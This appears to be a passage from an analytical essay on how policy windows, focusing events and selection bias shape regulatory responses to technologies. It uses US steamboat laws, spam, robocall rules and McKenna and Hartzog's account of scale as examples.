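Signé (2026) writes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments everywhere face more problems than they have the attention and resources to handle. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed an influential account of how some of them get taken up. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, three streams run separately: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have proposed, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. Occasionally a *policy window* opens, often briefly, and someone can join the three.

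A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that puts a problem on the agenda, can open such a window. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which varied a great deal. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a deadlock of some 14 years in Congress over oil-spill law, whereas the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less concrete change. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, also warns that not every event works as a focusing event.

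The flash crash fits Kingdon's account well. Prices had visibly collapsed, the exchanges had a proposal, and neither they nor the SEC had a reason to resist it. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was also sudden and public, and specialists had ideas ready, but the political conditions were missing because the administration in Washington preferred voluntary commitments.

Focusing events do not explain why institutions would act faster on overload than on principled objections. Most of the overload cases had no such event, because queues grow gradually. Dolly and the fake Biden calls, by contrast, suddenly drew attention to principled objections.

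### Deaths on steamboats

American steamboat laws are a useful check because they followed deaths rather than overload. Steamboats spread quickly after 1807, and fires, collisions and boiler explosions were common. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes three disasters and the three federal laws that came after them.

| Disaster | Deaths | Law | Time from the disaster | Main weakness of the law |
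|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | About 150 killed or missing | Act of July 1838 | 73 days | No definition of a safe boat |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | At least 70 | Act of August 1852 | 33 days | Enforcement stayed local |
| *Sultana*, April 1865 | More than 1,700 | Act of February 1871 | Almost 6 years | None that required another overhaul |

The Act of 1838 required steamboat owners to get a certificate from an inspector chosen by the local federal judge. Inspectors had to check that hulls were sound and engines safe, but Congress defined neither word, and it required only that boats carry "suitable" lifeboats. Judges knew little about steamboats and could not appoint anyone with a financial interest in building them, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. Standards therefore varied from place to place.

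The *Henry Clay* was wrecked while racing a rival down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. A court later acquitted its surviving officers of manslaughter, which suggests that the boat had its licence and that an inspector had thought two lifeboats enough. The Act of 1852 was much more precise. It listed permitted boiler materials, required a pressure test, set the number of lifeboats and made pilots and engineers pass an examination. It did not prohibit racing, and it still left enforcement to local officials.

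The *Sultana* broke even these rules. Its crew had pressed a reluctant boilermaker into patching a faulty boiler, and the boat carried more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Congress concluded that enforcement was now a bigger problem than the wording of the law, and in 1871 it created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors.

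Congress passed the Act of 1852 about as quickly as the SEC approved trading pauses, so harms other than overload can also prompt fast legislation. The deadliest disaster, the *Sultana*, had the slowest response. The *Henry Clay* killed far fewer people, but it sank close to New York City and many of its victims were rich and well known. The quick laws were also the weak ones, and almost 33 years passed between the first Act and the service that made the rules work. A short response time, whatever the kind of harm, may therefore mean only that legislators wanted to be seen to act.

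### Which cases people remember

Spam and robocalls are in the table because they overloaded something for long enough to become famous. An overload that an operator fixed quickly would not appear in it. For example, copyright owners can send an online platform so many infringement notices that handling each one becomes very expensive. McKenna and Hartzog explain that this gives platforms a strong incentive to build automated systems such as YouTube's Content ID, which handle the load but also block some lawful uses. Few people think of this as a technology that overwhelmed an institution, and it led to no new statute.

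Choosing cases from well-known laws could greatly exaggerate how often overload leads to a law. Suppose that of every 100 overloads, operators solve 70 by adding capacity, 20 fade away, and 10 lead to a law within two years. A historian who starts from well-known laws will find only those ten and conclude that overload brings a law within two years, though it does so one time in ten. Principled objections that fail are easier to find than overloads that lead to no law, because philosophers and campaigners publish their objections, as Hans Jonas did on cloning in 1974, while nobody keeps a record of every slow server.

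The list of 84 services that Schmitz and colleagues compiled comes closest to correcting for selection bias, because it could include a service whether or not the government had acted. Governments had taken no explicit step in nearly half of those cases, a much weaker record than the one in the table.

A different choice of cases could also make institutions seem quicker to act on principled objections. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. Its examples include novels, comic books, film, radio and video games, none of which overloaded any institution. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art" but turned against it when it threatened the Church's authority. But the article argues for restraint in lawmaking, so it focuses on overreactions and doesn't need to count the panics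 that led to no regulation. Wilson's studies of regulation had a milder form of this selection problem. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of his book, DeLong notes that Wilson admitted he had no particular basis for choosing the agencies.

The eighteen rows are therefore a set of comparisons, not a sample. They can show that a supposed rule has exceptions, but their average response time would be meaningless.

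### What a worry loses when people restate it as overload

If officials respond more reliably to overload, people with other worries have a reason to describe those worries as overload. Political scientists recognise the tactic, and *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, a Princeton teaching module, promises to show students how to change the politics they have into the politics they want. Restating a worry as overload can bring in a business that pays for the strained system, and it means a court doesn't have to judge what anyone said.

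A remedy for the capacity complaint does not address the original objection. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of a company whose software copied profiles from the networking site LinkedIn and used them to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave. Copying on that scale can also crash a website's server. Suppose the owner of a site with 365,000 profiles complains about the load and wins a limit of 1,000 pages a day on any outside program. The server recovers, but in a year the company has still copied every profile, and an employee whose boss learns that she is looking for a job has the same complaint as before.

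McKenna and Hartzog distinguish between scale as "more" and scale as "different". Vaccination is a beneficial example of scale as "different". A disease stops spreading only when enough people are immune, so 80 percent of the necessary vaccinations do not provide 80 percent of the protection. A stalled exchange is also "different", and officials notice it because the exchange stops working. Other effects of scale, such as the loss of anonymity in public places, can go unnoticed because they don't stop any equipment from working.

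McKenna and Hartzog describe three mistakes lawmakers make when they treat scale only as "more". Restating a worry as overload can lead to each of these mistakes.

- **Recognition.** Lawmakers look at one instance, find it trivial and assume that many instances are trivial too. McKenna and Hartzog's example is *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. One wastes a minute, but a web full of them can make people distrust everything online. An official who watches only for strained systems will miss this, because the websites run perfectly well.
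- **Framing.** The first description of a problem limits the solutions that people consider and the agencies they turn to. Regulators who see cryptocurrency as a financial product may overlook the pollution from the computers that produce it. Providers treated spam largely as a load to keep out of their systems, and their filters left small senders with a complaint about fairness that no regulator handles.
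- **Intervention.** Lawmakers who wait for clear effects, as they must with overload, run into the Collingridge dilemma. McKenna and Hartzog think that governments are making this mistake with facial recognition, which people now use to unlock phones and board planes.

Some objections, such as the one to a machine that chooses whom to kill, cannot be restated as complaints about capacity without losing their original point.

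McKenna and Hartzog recommend that lawmakers start by asking what a technology would do if nearly everyone used it, take precautions earlier and review their rules periodically. They also suggest that agencies may need the power to make rules without first proving harm to a particular person. This would remove one of the advantages that complaints about overload have over others. It would also give officials more room to act on fears that turn out to be wrong, the danger that *Law Proofing the Future* emphasises.

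### Whether a narrow first rule leads to better ones

Advocates who accept a narrow rule can reply that it creates powers and staff that later rules need, as the steamboat laws did. The vague Act of 1838 established that the federal government could inspect private boats, the Act of 1852 gave the inspectors something definite to check, and the inspection service formed in 1871 eventually passed its duties to the US Coast Guard, which still traces them to that Act. Telephone law developed similarly, from the 1991 Act to the FCC's ruling on cloned voices.

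Waiting can also do harm, as when the *Sultana* exploded while Congress was still on its second attempt. *Law Proofing the Future* adds two reasons why the next rule may never come. Agencies must follow such elaborate procedures to change a regulation that they often leave an outdated one alone. Early rules also tend to favour large companies, which can afford to comply and may then defend the rules against change. For example, when Mississippi recently required social networks to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and another, Mastodon, said it did not have the means to comply.

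The CAN-SPAM Act is the strongest counterexample among the cases. It was a narrow first federal rule, but it displaced stricter state laws and gave the FTC no extra staff, which made it harder to improve on. The 1991 Act had left most state laws standing and let recipients sue. A narrow rule seems more likely to lead to a better one if its wording is general, it assigns someone to enforce it, and it lets other governments go further.
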